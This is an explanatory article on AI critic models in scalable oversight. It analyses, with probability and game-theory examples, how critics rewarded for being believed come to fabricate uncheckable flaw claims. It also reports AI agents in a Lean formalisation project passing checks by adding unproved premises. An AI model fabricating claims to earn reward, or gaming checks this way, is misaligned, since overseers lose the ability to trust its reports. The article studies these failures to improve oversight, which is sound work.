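# Genuine and fabricated flaw claims that human evaluators cannot tell apart

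## How critics help people judge AI output

An AI critic is a language model that reads another model's answer and states what is wrong with it. Developers use critics to help people judge work that is slow or difficult to check, such as a long program or a mathematical proof. Developers also train models on these judgements, so if people keep approving answers that look good but contain errors, training produces more answers of that kind. Critics are one proposed solution to the problem of supervising work that people struggle to evaluate, which researchers call scalable oversight.

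The set-up has three roles. The policy is the model whose answers developers want to improve. The critic reads an answer and makes flaw claims, each stating one particular thing that is wrong with it. The evaluator, a person or a weaker model, reads both and gives a verdict; researchers call a model in this role a judge. A training program converts the verdict into a number, the reward, and adjusts the parameters of the policy and the critic to make high-reward outputs more probable. In a simple version, the policy gets reward when the evaluator approves the answer, and the critic gets it when the evaluator accepts the flaw claim. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) describes a recent case (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, with a model as evaluator). A single model acts as both policy and critic, solving problems in roughly half of each training batch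 and criticising solutions in the other half. A smaller judge model, which is not trained, decides who won.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard way to train language models on human judgements. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides it into three steps. First, a language model learns to follow instructions from examples. Then people compare answers to the same prompt, and a separate network, the reward model, learns to give the preferred answers higher scores. In the usual formula, given in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is σ(r(A) − r(B)), where r is the score and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z). Equal scores give an even chance, and a lead of two points gives 88%. In the last step, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores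 them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. The penalty is needed because the reward model only approximates what people want, and hard optimisation leads the language model to answers where the approximation fails. RLHF is now one of several training stages. Where a program can check the result, as with a numerical answer, developers can train on that check instead of human opinion, so critics matter most where no such check is possible.

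### Checking a flaw and finding it

The case for critics rests on the assumption that a flaw is easier to check once someone has pointed it out than it was to find. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) gives bugs in code as its example. An earlier paper, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018), makes a slightly different assumption, that for many tasks evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. It proposes to build on this in stages, with models trained on easy evaluations helping people carry out harder ones.

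Suppose a shop ships orders of 50 euros or more free of charge and otherwise charges 5 euros. The policy writes this function:

```python
def shipping_cost(order_total):
    if order_total > 50:
        return 0
    return 5
```

Under the rule, an order of exactly 50 euros ships free, but the comparison in the code excludes 50, so the customer pays for shipping. A reviewer who tests 20, 49, 51 and 200 gets the right result every time. If a critic writes that an order of exactly 50 costs 5 euros to ship, the evaluator can confirm it by running the function once. A careful reader would spot this mistake in four lines of code without help. Finding it in twenty thousand lines might take days, but checking the critic's claim would still take a minute.

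Saunders and colleagues also argue for critics by analogy with complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem requires. They treat the evaluator as a computer with a limited (polynomial) number of steps and the models as computers with no limit. If the evaluator has to demonstrate answers for a model to copy, training reaches only the problems the evaluator can solve alone, the class P. If the evaluator only has to check answers, training reaches NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to verify. With a critic, the evaluator checks only the objections. An answer is then good if there is no critique of it that the evaluator would recognise as valid, and problems of that form ("there is an answer such that every critique fails") make up a class one level higher, written Σ₂ᵖ. The analogy assumes that the evaluator can recognise a valid critique, so it is not evidence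 that people can.

Measurements support the general assumption, with exceptions. *Hard2Verify* (2025) had three models grade the individual steps of their own solutions to hard mathematics problems, and compared the grades with those of human annotators. Each model graded steps correctly more often than it had produced correct ones. This is fairly easy to achieve, since a model that approved every step would agree with the annotators exactly as often as its steps were correct. The models also had to find errors without being told where to look, which is the harder part of the work that a critic and an evaluator divide between them.

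Evaluating an answer can be no easier than generating it when the question is about a plain fact. *The Future of Facts* (2026) traces the idea that evaluation is easier to psychologists' distinction between recall and recognition, but cites a test on factual questions in which a model was no better at verifying answers than at generating them. This is unsurprising, because checking a bare date or name more or less requires knowing it. Leike and colleagues had already made an exception for yes-or-no questions for a related reason, adding that evaluation is easier again once the answer must come with an explanation. Saunders and colleagues describe a worse case, in which a proposal for solving climate change may depend on economic questions, and those may depend on climate forecasts, so that no step is easier to evaluate than the one before.

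A critic can itself go wrong in two ways. It can pass a flawed answer, which is a missed flaw, or object to a sound one, which is a false alarm. Setting a critic to report more of its suspicions generally reduces the first error and increases the second. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe how OpenAI handled this when it trained a model to review code. They wanted flaw claims that maximise

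P(correct) × C(saved) − C(verification) − P(incorrect) × C(false alarm),

where each C is a cost: the cost that a true finding saves, the cost of checking it, and the damage a false one does. Take invented figures. A claim with a 60% chance of being right would save an hour, takes ten minutes to check, and does another twenty minutes' harm if wrong. Its expected value is 36 − 10 − 8 = 18 minutes. If the check takes two hours, the same claim has a value of −92 minutes, and the evaluator would have been better off without it. Even this sum supposes that a check, once paid for, settles the matter.

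The right balance between missed flaws and false alarms depends on what the critic is for. Trębacz and colleagues accepted more missed flaws in the reviewer they gave to programmers, because people stop using a reviewer that raises too many false alarms. For automated checks used in training, they prefer to tolerate oversensitivity in order to catch as many mistakes as possible. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) give a reason for this preference in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. A judge that endorses a wrong answer teaches the policy that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while one that rejects a right answer only withholds a reward. This argument holds as long as the wrongful rejections are spread across different kinds of answers. If the judge keeps rejecting one kind of sound answer, the policy will learn to avoid it.

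### The summarisation experiments of 2022

Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI were the first to show critics of this kind helping people on a realistic task. The task was topic-based summarisation, which means summarising what a short story, encyclopaedia article or news report contains on one topic. In one example, the model was asked for a story's setting and answered that it takes place in a medieval kingdom. The critique was that the answer should mention that the setting is a video game. The researchers collected more than 6,000 questions with summaries, had contractors write critiques of model answers, and trained language models to imitate those critiques. They trained one model both to summarise and to criticise, so that the critic would have all the knowledge the summariser had.

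They then asked contractors to find as many flaws as they could in summaries of longer texts. Some contractors worked alone, while others saw eight critiques from the model, sorted by how helpful the model estimated each to be, and could adopt any of them by pressing a button. There were three kinds of summary: one written by the model, one written honestly by a person, and one that the same person wrote to mislead, with a flaw that was hard to detect.

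With help, the contractors found about 50% more flaws in about the same time, not counting the time spent writing up the extra ones. Contractors without help found something to criticise in 54% of the model's summaries, compared with 78% for those with help. With help, the average rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9 on a seven-point scale. Most of the extra flaws were minor, but the number of serious ones also rose.

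Saunders and colleagues note that a contractor who is shown eight critiques may adopt some that are wrong, in which case a longer list of flaws would be a sign of credulity. They tested for this with the misleading summaries. The writer of each one recorded the flaw they had planted and later checked whether other contractors had found it. Contractors found the intended flaw 27% of the time without help and 45% with it. The summary writers judged 73% of the unassisted critiques valid and 71% of the assisted ones, so the help had not made the contractors noticeably more gullible. With help, the number of valid critiques per summary rose from 0.62 to 0.96.

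This is solid evidence that critics can help. The researchers could separate good objections from bad because somebody already knew where the flaw was, which nobody does outside an experiment. Even here, on texts that anyone could read through, they rejected more than a quarter of the contractors' critiques, whether or not a model had helped. OpenAI acknowledges in its overview for general readers, *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), that the task was easy, since people need only about ten minutes to evaluate a summary.

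The models also detected some flaws that they did not mention in their critiques. To measure this, the researchers drew two summaries from the model and chose the better one in two ways. The first used the model's estimated probability that each summary contained a flaw. In the second, the model wrote a critique of each summary, and people rated how serious the criticism was. Choosing by probability gave better summaries than choosing by critique, and the difference did not shrink in larger models.

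The gap between models' ability to detect flawed output and their ability to state the flaws did not appear on every task. On artificial problems such as addition, where a program could check every critique, models were better at critiquing than at detecting. A model can also be right to suspect an output without there being a specific flaw to state. Saunders and colleagues suggest that a model might recognise from the writing style which contractor wrote a summary, and guess that this contractor's work tends to be poor. Whatever the reason, if the model states no flaw, the evaluator has nothing to check.

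### From summaries to code and proofs

The critics of 2022 learned only by imitation, so their training never rewarded them for convincing anyone. Since then, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) has applied the approach to computer code with CriticGPT, a critic trained by RLHF, and *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) has applied it to mathematical proofs.

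Code review by critics has become routine. According to Trębacz and colleagues, a model reviews every proposed code change inside OpenAI, and by October 2025 it was also reviewing more than 100,000 a day for outside users. OpenAI's programmers changed their code after 52.7% of the model's comments. That figure measures how often they accepted a flaw claim, and it is close to how often the claims were true only if they checked them first. In *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, Kerner (2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, funded by a company that sells AI code review. In the survey, 47% of respondents said their organisations rely on AI agents to review code that the same agents wrote, and only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-written changes as thoroughly as human ones.

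As critics review harder material, more of their claims are hard to check quickly. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) covers bugs where software breaks unwritten rules for how it should behave. These bugs seldom cause the visible failures that automated tools look for. The shipping function would have this kind of bug if the shop had never recorded whether 50 euros counts. Running it with 50 would show the charge but not whether it was a mistake.

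Another example comes from *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), for which 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from the *Nature* family of journals. One scientist wrote that an AI reviewer seemed to be right that a paper's code lacked a certain check, but admitted to not having read all of the code, so the check might have been elsewhere. Confirming that something is missing requires reading everything, which the critic was meant to spare people from doing. Saunders and colleagues had noted, as a limit of their own work, that a misleading critique of a good answer may be indistinguishable from a good critique of a poor one. What do the critic and the policy learn when the evaluator cannot check a flaw even after the critic has pointed it out?

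## When a true and an invented flaw claim look the same

The shop in the earlier example has no recorded rule for an order of exactly 50 euros. A critic objects that the function wrongly charges for shipping on such an order, and a test run shows the charge. If the shop wants the charge, the claim is fabricated, meaning it names a flaw the answer does not have. Otherwise, the claim is genuine. The critic's message and the test result are the same in both cases.

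A standard way to state this uses the likelihood ratio. Let e be everything the evaluator has to go on: the critic's message, or its silence, and the results of whatever checks the evaluator can run. Then

LR = P(e | the flaw is real) / P(e | the flaw is not real).

By Bayes' rule, the evaluator should multiply the prior odds that the flaw is real by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the flaw is real divided by its probability if the flaw is not real. A genuine and a fabricated claim are indistinguishable when these two probabilities are equal. The ratio is then 1, so the evaluator's belief should stay where it was before the critic said anything.

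Suppose that 30% of a policy's answers are flawed and that the evaluator can check nothing, so the only evidence is whether the critic objects. Suppose also, for now, that each flawed answer has a single flaw, which the critic names correctly whenever it objects to that answer. Of 1,000 answers, 300 are flawed and 700 are sound. A cautious critic objects to 80% of the flawed answers and 5% of the sound ones, making 240 true objections and 35 false ones. After an objection, the evaluator should put the probability of a flaw at 240/275, or 87%. A suspicious critic also objects to 80% of the flawed answers, but it objects to 60% of the sound ones, making 420 false objections. The probability of a flaw after an objection is then only 240/660, or 36%. An indiscriminate critic objects to every answer, so the probability stays at 30% however well the objections are written.

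| Critic | Objects to flawed answers | Objects to sound answers | Likelihood ratio of an objection | Belief after an objection | Belief after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 80% | 5% | 16 | 87% | 8% |
| Suspicious | 80% | 60% | 1.33 | 36% | 18% |
| Indiscriminate | 100% | 100% | 1 | 30% | never silent |

The cautious and suspicious critics miss the same number of flaws, so a test that counted only missed flaws would rate them equally. But suppose an evaluator must approve or reject each answer, and both kinds of error are equally bad. The suspicious critic doesn't help this evaluator, because the answer is less than 50% likely to be flawed whether or not the critic objects. The best policy is therefore to approve every answer, which is right 70% of the time, the same as with no critic. With the cautious critic, the evaluator can be right about 90% of the time.

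### Partial evidence

Evidence seldom has a likelihood ratio of exactly 1, so it helps to measure how close two situations are to looking the same. Statisticians use the total variation distance (TV), which Bates and Tecchio (2024) define in *Modern Mathematical Statistics* as the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they never overlap. The cautious critic objects to flawed answers with probability 0.80 and to sound ones with probability 0.05, so the distance between the two cases is 0.75.

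If the flaw is as likely to be real as not beforehand, the best accuracy that any evaluator can reach is

½ (1 + TV).

To prove this, suppose the evidence has distribution P₁ when the flaw is real and P₀ when it is not. Any rule for judging claims amounts to a set A of evidence on which the evaluator believes the claim. At even odds, the rule's error rate is ½[P₀(A) + 1 − P₁(A)] = ½[1 − (P₁(A) − P₀(A))]. The evaluator minimizes this by making P₁(A) − P₀(A) as large as possible, which means believing the claim exactly when the likelihood ratio is above 1. The largest possible difference is, by definition, the total variation distance. The best possible accuracy is therefore 87.5% with the cautious critic, 60% with the suspicious one, and 50% with the indiscriminate one.

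Bates and Tecchio also work out the distance for two bell curves, which is a fair model of a check that yields a noisy score. If the score averages three standard deviations higher when the flaw is real, the distance is about 0.87 and the best accuracy is 93%. The best accuracy falls to 69% when the gap is one standard deviation and to 52% when it is 0.1 standard deviations.

An evaluator can make up for a weak check by repeating it, provided the repetitions are independent. If the average scores of genuine and fabricated claims differ by a tenth of a standard deviation, a hundred independent scores separate them as well as one score would if the gap were a whole standard deviation. If the gap is zero, repetition gains nothing. The lecture notes of Balakrishnan and Tong (2020), in *Advanced Statistical Theory I*, show more generally that the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a related measure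 of difference, grows in proportion to the number of independent observations, so if it is zero for one observation, it is zero for any number of them. Asking ten evaluators doesn't help either if they all lack the same piece of knowledge needed to tell the claims apart.

Whatever rule an evaluator follows, the probability that they believe a genuine flaw claim can exceed the probability that they believe a fabricated one by at most the total variation distance between the evidence that comes with each. At a distance of 0.04, the evaluator accepts at most four more genuine claims than fabricated ones in every hundred of each. At zero, the evaluator is equally likely to believe either kind.

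### Believing a claim without checking it

In the example with 1,000 answers the evaluator checked nothing, and the cautious critic still moved belief from 30% to 87%. So a claim can be uncheckable, meaning that the evaluator cannot settle whether it is true with the time, tools and knowledge available, and still carry information. Splitting the evidence into the critic's message m and the check results c shows where the information comes from:

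LR = [P(m | real) / P(m | not real)] × [P(c | m, real) / P(c | m, not real)].

The factor on the right is the contribution of the checks. It is either very large or close to zero for a checkable claim, and exactly 1 for the claim about the 50-euro order. The factor on the left is the claim's value as testimony, which depends on who makes it and how. For example, a patient who cannot read a scan still learns a good deal from the radiologist's report.

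The evaluator cannot work out the value of testimony from the message alone. If all 275 of the cautious critic's objections are equally fluent and detailed, the evaluator cannot pick out the 35 false ones and accepts every objection with the same probability q, even though it is reasonable to give each an 87% chance of being true. The testimony is worth having only because the critic rarely objects to a sound answer, and nothing the evaluator does on reading an objection keeps such objections rare.

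Whether true and invented claims look the same therefore depends on the critic's incentives as well as on the depth of the flaw. Suppose further training turns the cautious critic into the suspicious one. The answers, the flaws and the evaluator are unchanged, but the likelihood ratio of an objection drops from 16 to 1.33. An evaluator who relies on the critic's old record will still give an objection an 87% chance of being right, when the correct figure is 36%. To detect the change, someone has to test the critic on answers whose flaws are already known, and the results apply to other answers only if the critic behaves the same way on both.

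### False, trivial and accidentally right

The definition of a fabricated claim leaves out intent, so it includes honest mistakes. A critic that misreads a program may write the same sentence as one that makes up a bug because reporting bugs earns reward, and an evaluator who believes the claim is equally wrong in both cases. As critics become more capable, they should misread programs less often, but they may also get better at making things up. Developers who see only the rate of false objections cannot tell whether they need a more capable critic to reduce misreadings or different incentives to reduce invention.

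A nitpick is a genuine claim about a flaw that does not matter. Anyone can confirm that the shipping function accepts a negative order total, since it returns 5 for an order of −10 euros. If the evaluator rejects an answer after confirming any flaw, a critic can get sound work rejected without inventing anything. Even after confirming a flaw, the evaluator may be unable to tell whether it matters. The negative total matters only if some other part of the shop's program can produce one, and finding that out may require reading the whole program.

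An evaluator can also reach the right verdict for a wrong reason. Suppose the shop's rule is on record, so that the function is wrong about 50 euros, but the critic objects that it will fail when thousands of customers order at once. The evaluator cannot test this claim, believes it and correctly rejects the function, although the claim is false. In the example with 1,000 answers, suppose the cautious critic names the wrong flaw in a quarter of its 240 objections to flawed answers. An answer it objects to still has an 87% chance of being flawed, but only 180 of its 275 flaw claims, or 65%, are genuine.

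Most experiments measure only whether the judge's verdict is right. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) point out in *FindTheFlaws* that studies of scalable oversight have paid far less attention to whether judges identify the real error when they reject a flawed solution. Without knowing this, they argue, researchers can be less confident that a method will carry over to harder problems. In the longer version of the paper, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) give an example from debate, in which two models argue before a judge. If the judge's accuracy falls as questions get harder, the judge may be finding the arguments difficult, or the debaters may have turned to false claims because the truth no longer gives them much advantage. Researchers could tell these explanations apart with a record of where each flaw really is, but not from verdicts alone.

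Recchia and colleagues compiled such records for long solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, programming, law and the constructed language Lojban. Experts either confirmed that a solution was correct or marked its errors. The researchers then asked models from 2024 and 2025 to say whether a solution was flawed and to name the error. Another model judged whether the error named was the one the expert had described. Success at one task did not guarantee success at the other. On a set of difficult science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini at telling flawed solutions from correct ones, but worse at naming the errors. On medical questions, one clinician working alone named the error in 34% of flawed answers, while the best model named it in 80%.

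One of their tests used arguments about whether a given program was correct. When an argument reached the wrong verdict, the best model identified what was wrong with the argument 77% of the time, and a human expert 60%. The researchers also selected about 300 arguments that reached the right verdict but did not identify the program's actual errors. On these, the best model succeeded 40% of the time and the human expert 26%. The researchers found that both models and people had often missed subtle errors in arguments that came to the right conclusion.

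The low scores may partly reflect the task. Recchia and colleagues caution that the experts agreed so little that some items may have no single right answer, and a grader can count two descriptions of one error as two errors. Still, the drop is large for both the models and the people, as one would expect if readers become less careful once they agree with a conclusion. It suggests that an evaluator who already suspects an answer is wrong will have trouble noticing that the critic's reason for rejecting it is false.

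### Claims that are hard to classify

Some claims can be refuted but not confirmed. For example, the claim that a paper's code lacks a certain check would be refuted by finding the check, but an unsuccessful search would not prove the check is missing. Let s be the chance that the evaluator's search would find the check if it were there. When the search finds nothing, the likelihood ratio in favour of the claim is 1/(1 − s). A quick look with s = 0.2 gives a ratio of 1.25 and raises belief in the claim from 50% to 56%. A thorough search with s = 0.9 gives a ratio of 10 and raises it from 50% to 91%. The total variation distance here is s, so the claim becomes easier to judge in proportion to how thoroughly the evaluator searches. A false claim of an omission is therefore least likely to be caught when it concerns the code the evaluator is least likely to read.

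The opposite case is the claim that a program fails on some input. An evaluator can confirm it by finding a failing input, but can't refute it with any number of successful runs. If the critic names the input, the evaluator can confirm or refute the claim with one run. How easily an evaluator can check an objection therefore depends partly on how the critic words it.

A critic may also find a real flaw and explain it wrongly. Suppose it correctly reports that an order of 50 euros costs 5 euros to ship, but adds that this is because the function rounded the total down. The actual cause is an incorrect comparison, and the function does no rounding. The report is best treated as two claims, a genuine one about what the program does and a fabricated one about why. The evaluator can confirm the behaviour by running the function, and may then accept the explanation too. In a large program, the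 false explanation could lead a programmer to repair the wrong part.

A flaw does not always have a definite location, even for someone who knows the right answer. Recchia and colleagues gave the model o3 both the correct and the flawed version of each solution and asked it to find the first error. Its answer matched that of the people who had written the solutions 91% of the time in mathematics and 79% of the time on the science questions. Some of the disagreements will be the model's mistakes, but reasoning can also go wrong gradually, and then two careful readers may blame different steps. For such solutions, the line between a genuine claim and a wrongly explained one is a little vague.

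### When better tools settle a claim

A claim that nobody can check this year may be easy to check next year. In October 2026, Axiom Math released a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The original proof filled roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of AI agents, which rewrote the proof in 24 days as 43.1 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The work exposed errors in the published arguments. Most were minor, such as misprints, mistakes in tables and missing assumptions, but 34 departures from the published record were noteworthy.

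The most substantial flaw concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, on which the classification depends. A Chinese press report, 机器之心's *数十agent，24天挑战数学界巨型工程，还揪出40年前漏洞* (2026), explains that in 1986 the mathematician John Walter assumed that a certain operation on groups of a particular family always leads back to simple groups of the same family. The agents found that applying it to PSL₂(49) leads to PSL₂(7), which lies outside the family.

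If one critic in 1990 had objected to Walter's step and another to a sound step in a neighbouring paper, neither giving details, the two objections would have looked the same to all but a few specialists. By 2026, evaluators could tell them apart with Lean, which accepts a proof of a step only if the step follows from what came before. But a specialist can verify the counterexample by hand, so a critic who had supplied it in 1990 would have made a checkable claim even then. Whether a claim is checkable therefore depends on the claim itself, the support the critic gives for it, and the evaluator and their tools.

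The same episode shows how a genuine flaw claim can lead to a wrong verdict. Cook (2026) explains in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the theorem is true, although its 1986 proof relied on a false assertion, and that Axiom supplied a new proof. An evaluator who correctly confirmed the counterexample would still have been wrong to reject the theorem. Anyone reporting a flaw has to make clear whether they dispute the argument or the conclusion.

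Another of the errors looked minor at first. In a book by Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith, a lemma states that two quantities are equal, but for the group SL₂(5) one of them is 1 where the equation requires 2. Replacing the equation with an inequality repairs the lemma. But 机器之心 reports that later reasoning had relied on the equation, so the team had to extend an earlier argument to cover the affected cases. An evaluator who looked only at the lemma could have confirmed the flaw in minutes without learning how much depended on the equation.

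Lean checks whether a conclusion follows from stated premises, but it does not settle other objections. Early in the project, agents repeatedly completed their tasks by adding an unproved premise. The report compares this to showing that a bridge can carry heavy lorries by assuming that its piers are strong enough. Lean accepted these proofs because the conclusions followed from the premises, and Axiom had to delete tens of thousands of lines that relied on them. To judge whether a proof assumes too much, someone must compare the formal statement with the intended one. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use Lean, therefore advises readers to run further tests on AI-written Lean code before relying on it.

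The formal proof may also use a different argument from the written one. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) examines OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can blow up, and finds that the Lean version does not correspond to the written argument. It also shows that translating written mathematics faithfully is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which no program can solve in every case. A valid Lean proof establishes the statement it formalises, whatever argument it uses. But if a critic objects to a step of the written proof that the Lean version never uses, the computer check does not help the evaluator judge the objection.

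## What the critic is paid for when its claims cannot be checked

Suppose a critic earns 1 when the evaluator believes its flaw claim, loses c when the evaluator rejects it, and earns nothing for staying silent. If the evaluator believes the claim with probability q, the acceptance probability, an objection earns on average

q − (1 − q)c.

Suppose the critic gains 1 when the evaluator accepts its objection, loses c when the evaluator rejects it, and gets 0 for staying silent. If the evaluator accepts with probability q, objecting has a higher expected reward than silence when q is greater than c/(1 + c). Whether the flaw is real affects the reward only through q, and q is the same for genuine and fabricated claims that the evaluator cannot tell apart. No value of c will therefore make the critic object to flawed answers and pass sound ones. If q is 0.6 and c is 1, an objection earns 0.2 on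 average, so the critic does best by objecting to every answer. If c is 2, an objection loses 0.2 on average, so the critic does best by never objecting, even when it has found a serious flaw.

A critic does not have to reason its way to this behaviour, because training reinforces any claim that the evaluator believes, true or false.

A penalty works when the evaluator has enough evidence. If the evaluator believes 90% of genuine claims and 20% of fabricated ones, then at c = 1 a genuine claim earns 0.8 on average and a fabricated one loses 0.6. The threshold c/(1 + c) has to lie between the two acceptance probabilities, so the range of workable penalties is narrow when the total variation distance is small. At a distance of 0.04, the evaluator might believe 62% of genuine claims and 58% of fabricated ones, and c would have to lie between about 1.4 and 1.6. Acceptance probabilities also vary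 by subject, so a penalty that works for claims about database code may not work for claims about encryption.

The critic's position is worse when searching for a real flaw lowers its reward. In the earlier example, 30% of answers are flawed. Suppose a critic that searches finds the flaw in 80% of those, or 24% of all answers, and each search lowers its reward by 0.05, perhaps because the developers penalize long reasoning. The evaluator still believes 60% of claims, whether genuine or fabricated.

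| What the critic does | Average reward at c = 1 | Average reward at c = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Invents a flaw in every answer without searching | 0.20 | −0.20 |
| Searches, and invents a flaw if it finds none | 0.15 | −0.25 |
| Searches, and objects only if it finds a flaw | −0.002 | −0.098 |
| Stays silent | 0 | 0 |

Developers want a critic that searches for flaws and reports only those it finds, but under both penalties this critic receives a lower reward than one that reports nothing. If searching did not reduce its reward, the reward at c = 1 would rise to 0.048, still only a quarter of the reward for inventing flaws, because the critic finds nothing to report in 76% of answers.

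To make searching worthwhile, the evaluator has to believe genuine claims more often than fabricated ones. If a search costs k and finds a flaw with probability f, searching first beats inventing a flaw every time when

f(1 + c)(q₁ − q₀) > k,

where q₁ and q₀ are the acceptance probabilities of genuine and fabricated claims. With the figures above and c = 1, the difference has to exceed about ten percentage points. Even then, the critic will go on inventing flaws whenever its search fails, unless q₀ is below c/(1 + c).

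### An evaluator who knows the critic's incentives

These calculations hold q fixed, but an evaluator who sees a critic object to everything will probably stop believing it. Economists study this as cheap talk, in which an informed sender passes free, unverifiable messages to a receiver. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* places cheap talk at one end of a continuum and verifiable disclosure, where the sender can withhold information but cannot lie, at the other. Flaw claims fall along a similar continuum, with uncheckable claims at the cheap-talk end.

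The standard model comes from *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982). In equilibrium, where neither side could do better by changing only its own behaviour, the sender divides the possible facts into ranges and reveals only which range the truth is in. The more similar the two sides' preferences, the more informative the messages can be.

Suppose a flaw's severity is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10. The evaluator wants to rate it correctly, but the critic does best with a rating one point too high. If the critic named a number, it would add a point, and the evaluator would learn to subtract one. The critic can still convey information with a coarser report, calling severities below 3 "minor" and the rest "serious". The evaluator then rates minor flaws 1.5 and serious ones 6.5, the midpoints of the two ranges. At severity 3, the rating that suits the critic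 best is 4, which is equally far from 1.5 and 6.5, so the critic has no reason to shift the boundary. If the critic did best with ratings 2.5 points too high, the boundary would fall to 0, and the report would convey no information because only one range would be left.

This critic exaggerates, but it still prefers a higher rating for a worse flaw. The preferences of a critic rewarded only for being believed don't depend on the truth at all. Lipnowski and Ravid (2020), in *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives*, analyse senders of this kind, such as a salesperson who earns more commission on some products than on others. They show that all the messages such a sender uses in equilibrium must bring it the same reward, since otherwise it would send only those with the highest reward.

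Suppose the critic's reward always rises with p, the probability the evaluator assigns to the flaw being real. If one message led to a p of 20% and another to 60%, the critic would send the second whatever it knew. In equilibrium, every message must therefore lead to the same p. Because the evaluator's beliefs after the different messages must average to the prior, p stays at 30% in the example, and the evaluator learns nothing even if the critic has found the flaw and described it exactly.

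The result is slightly weaker if the evaluator gives a yes-or-no verdict, because the reward then changes only when the verdict does. In the earlier example, 300 of the 1,000 answers are flawed, and the critic loses c for a rejected claim. In one equilibrium, the critic objects to all 300 flawed answers and to 300 of the 700 sound ones. Half of its objections are then right, so an evaluator who minds both kinds of error equally has no reason to prefer either verdict and can accept objections with probability c/(1 + c). At that rate, the critic's average reward is zero whether it objects or stays silent.

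The critic does pass on some information, since its silence proves an answer sound. But the evaluator is right about the 400 silent cases and half of the 600 objections, or 70% overall, which is the same accuracy it would get by approving everything without a critic. The arrangement is also fragile. *Robust Communication* (2025) points out that senders in such equilibria have no incentive for honesty, because they must be indifferent between all the messages they use. If finding out which answers are flawed took any effort, this critic would do better not to look.

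A sender can convey useful information when its reward depends on more than one of the receiver's beliefs. Lipnowski and Ravid give the example of a seller with several products who wants to make a sale but does not mind which product the buyer chooses. The seller can credibly say which product is best, since lying about that would gain nothing. Similarly, a critic that gets the same reward for any accepted claim may have no motive to blame step 9 of a proof when it knows the error is in step 4. It still has an incentive to mislead about whether there is an error at all.

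The argument that cheap talk carries no information assumes that sending a message does not itself lower the critic's reward, that nobody checks the messages, and that the reward never depends on the truth. An occasional audit with penalties would make the reward depend on the truth. The argument also assumes that the evaluator knows how the critic earns its reward and draws the right conclusions, and that the critic has fully adapted to the evaluator. Real training often violates these two assumptions. A critic that starts out by imitating honest reviewers may still be informative when training stops. A judge model that developers keep fixed cannot become more sceptical, so the critic can continue to collect reward for invented flaws, and the evaluator ends up with false beliefs, which is worse than learning nothing.

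### Dentists and a patient who needed no filling

People face the same problem when they buy what economists call credence goods. Kerschbamer and Sutter's *The Economics of Credence Goods* defines these as goods where the seller diagnoses what the buyer needs and the buyer cannot verify the diagnosis. Medical treatment and repairs are typical examples. A mechanic who says that a car needs a new gearbox is acting as a critic, and he profits if the customer believes him.

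In *Health Services as Credence Goods*, Gottschalk, Mimra and Waibel (2017) measured how often experts in this position make false claims. They sent one healthy man in his twenties to 180 randomly chosen dentists in the Swiss canton of Zurich, always with the same X-ray, which showed a small patch of decay that had not gone beyond the enamel. Swiss guidelines advise against filling such a patch, and four dentists working with the researchers independently agreed that he needed no treatment.

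Of the 180 dentists, 50 (28%) recommended at least one filling. These dentists recommended between one and six fillings each, and their cost estimates averaged 535 Swiss francs, with a median of 444. Together they proposed filling at least 13 different teeth. The X-ray also showed two even smaller patches and a harmless shadow, but misreading these would not easily account for so many teeth.

Less busy dentists recommended fillings more often. Dentists who recommended one could offer an appointment after 6.2 working days on average, compared with 9.8 for the others, and each extra day of waiting was associated with a fall of about one percentage point in the chance of an unnecessary recommendation. In half of the visits, the patient said he had sent the X-ray to a website where dentists give free opinions. This made no significant difference, with 24 of 90 dentists recommending a filling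 when he mentioned it and 26 of 90 when he didn't. Gottschalk and colleagues suggest that dentists may have expected to be able to justify their advice whatever the dentists on the website said.

Some of the 50 dentists may have made honest mistakes. The four reference dentists thought the case left hardly any room for error, but the researchers could not rule it out. They note that error alone would not explain why the rate of unnecessary recommendations varied with the patient's clothes. When he did not mention the website, 38% of dentists made one if he dressed as a student and 20% if he wore an expensive suit. The cause makes little difference to the patient. If 30% of people with similar X-rays needed a filling and dentists never missed one, a recommendation would raise the probability that he needed one from 30% to only 60%.

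The other 130 dentists gave correct advice, although the patient could not have detected a lie. Professional ethics or concern for their reputation evidently restrained many of them. The simple payoff formula leaves out such motives, so it predicts too much dishonesty here. A critic may also start training with habits of honesty learned from human text. Unlike a dentist's fees, however, the critic's reward directly determines how training adjusts the parameters that produce those habits.

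### Human ratings anchored by known bugs

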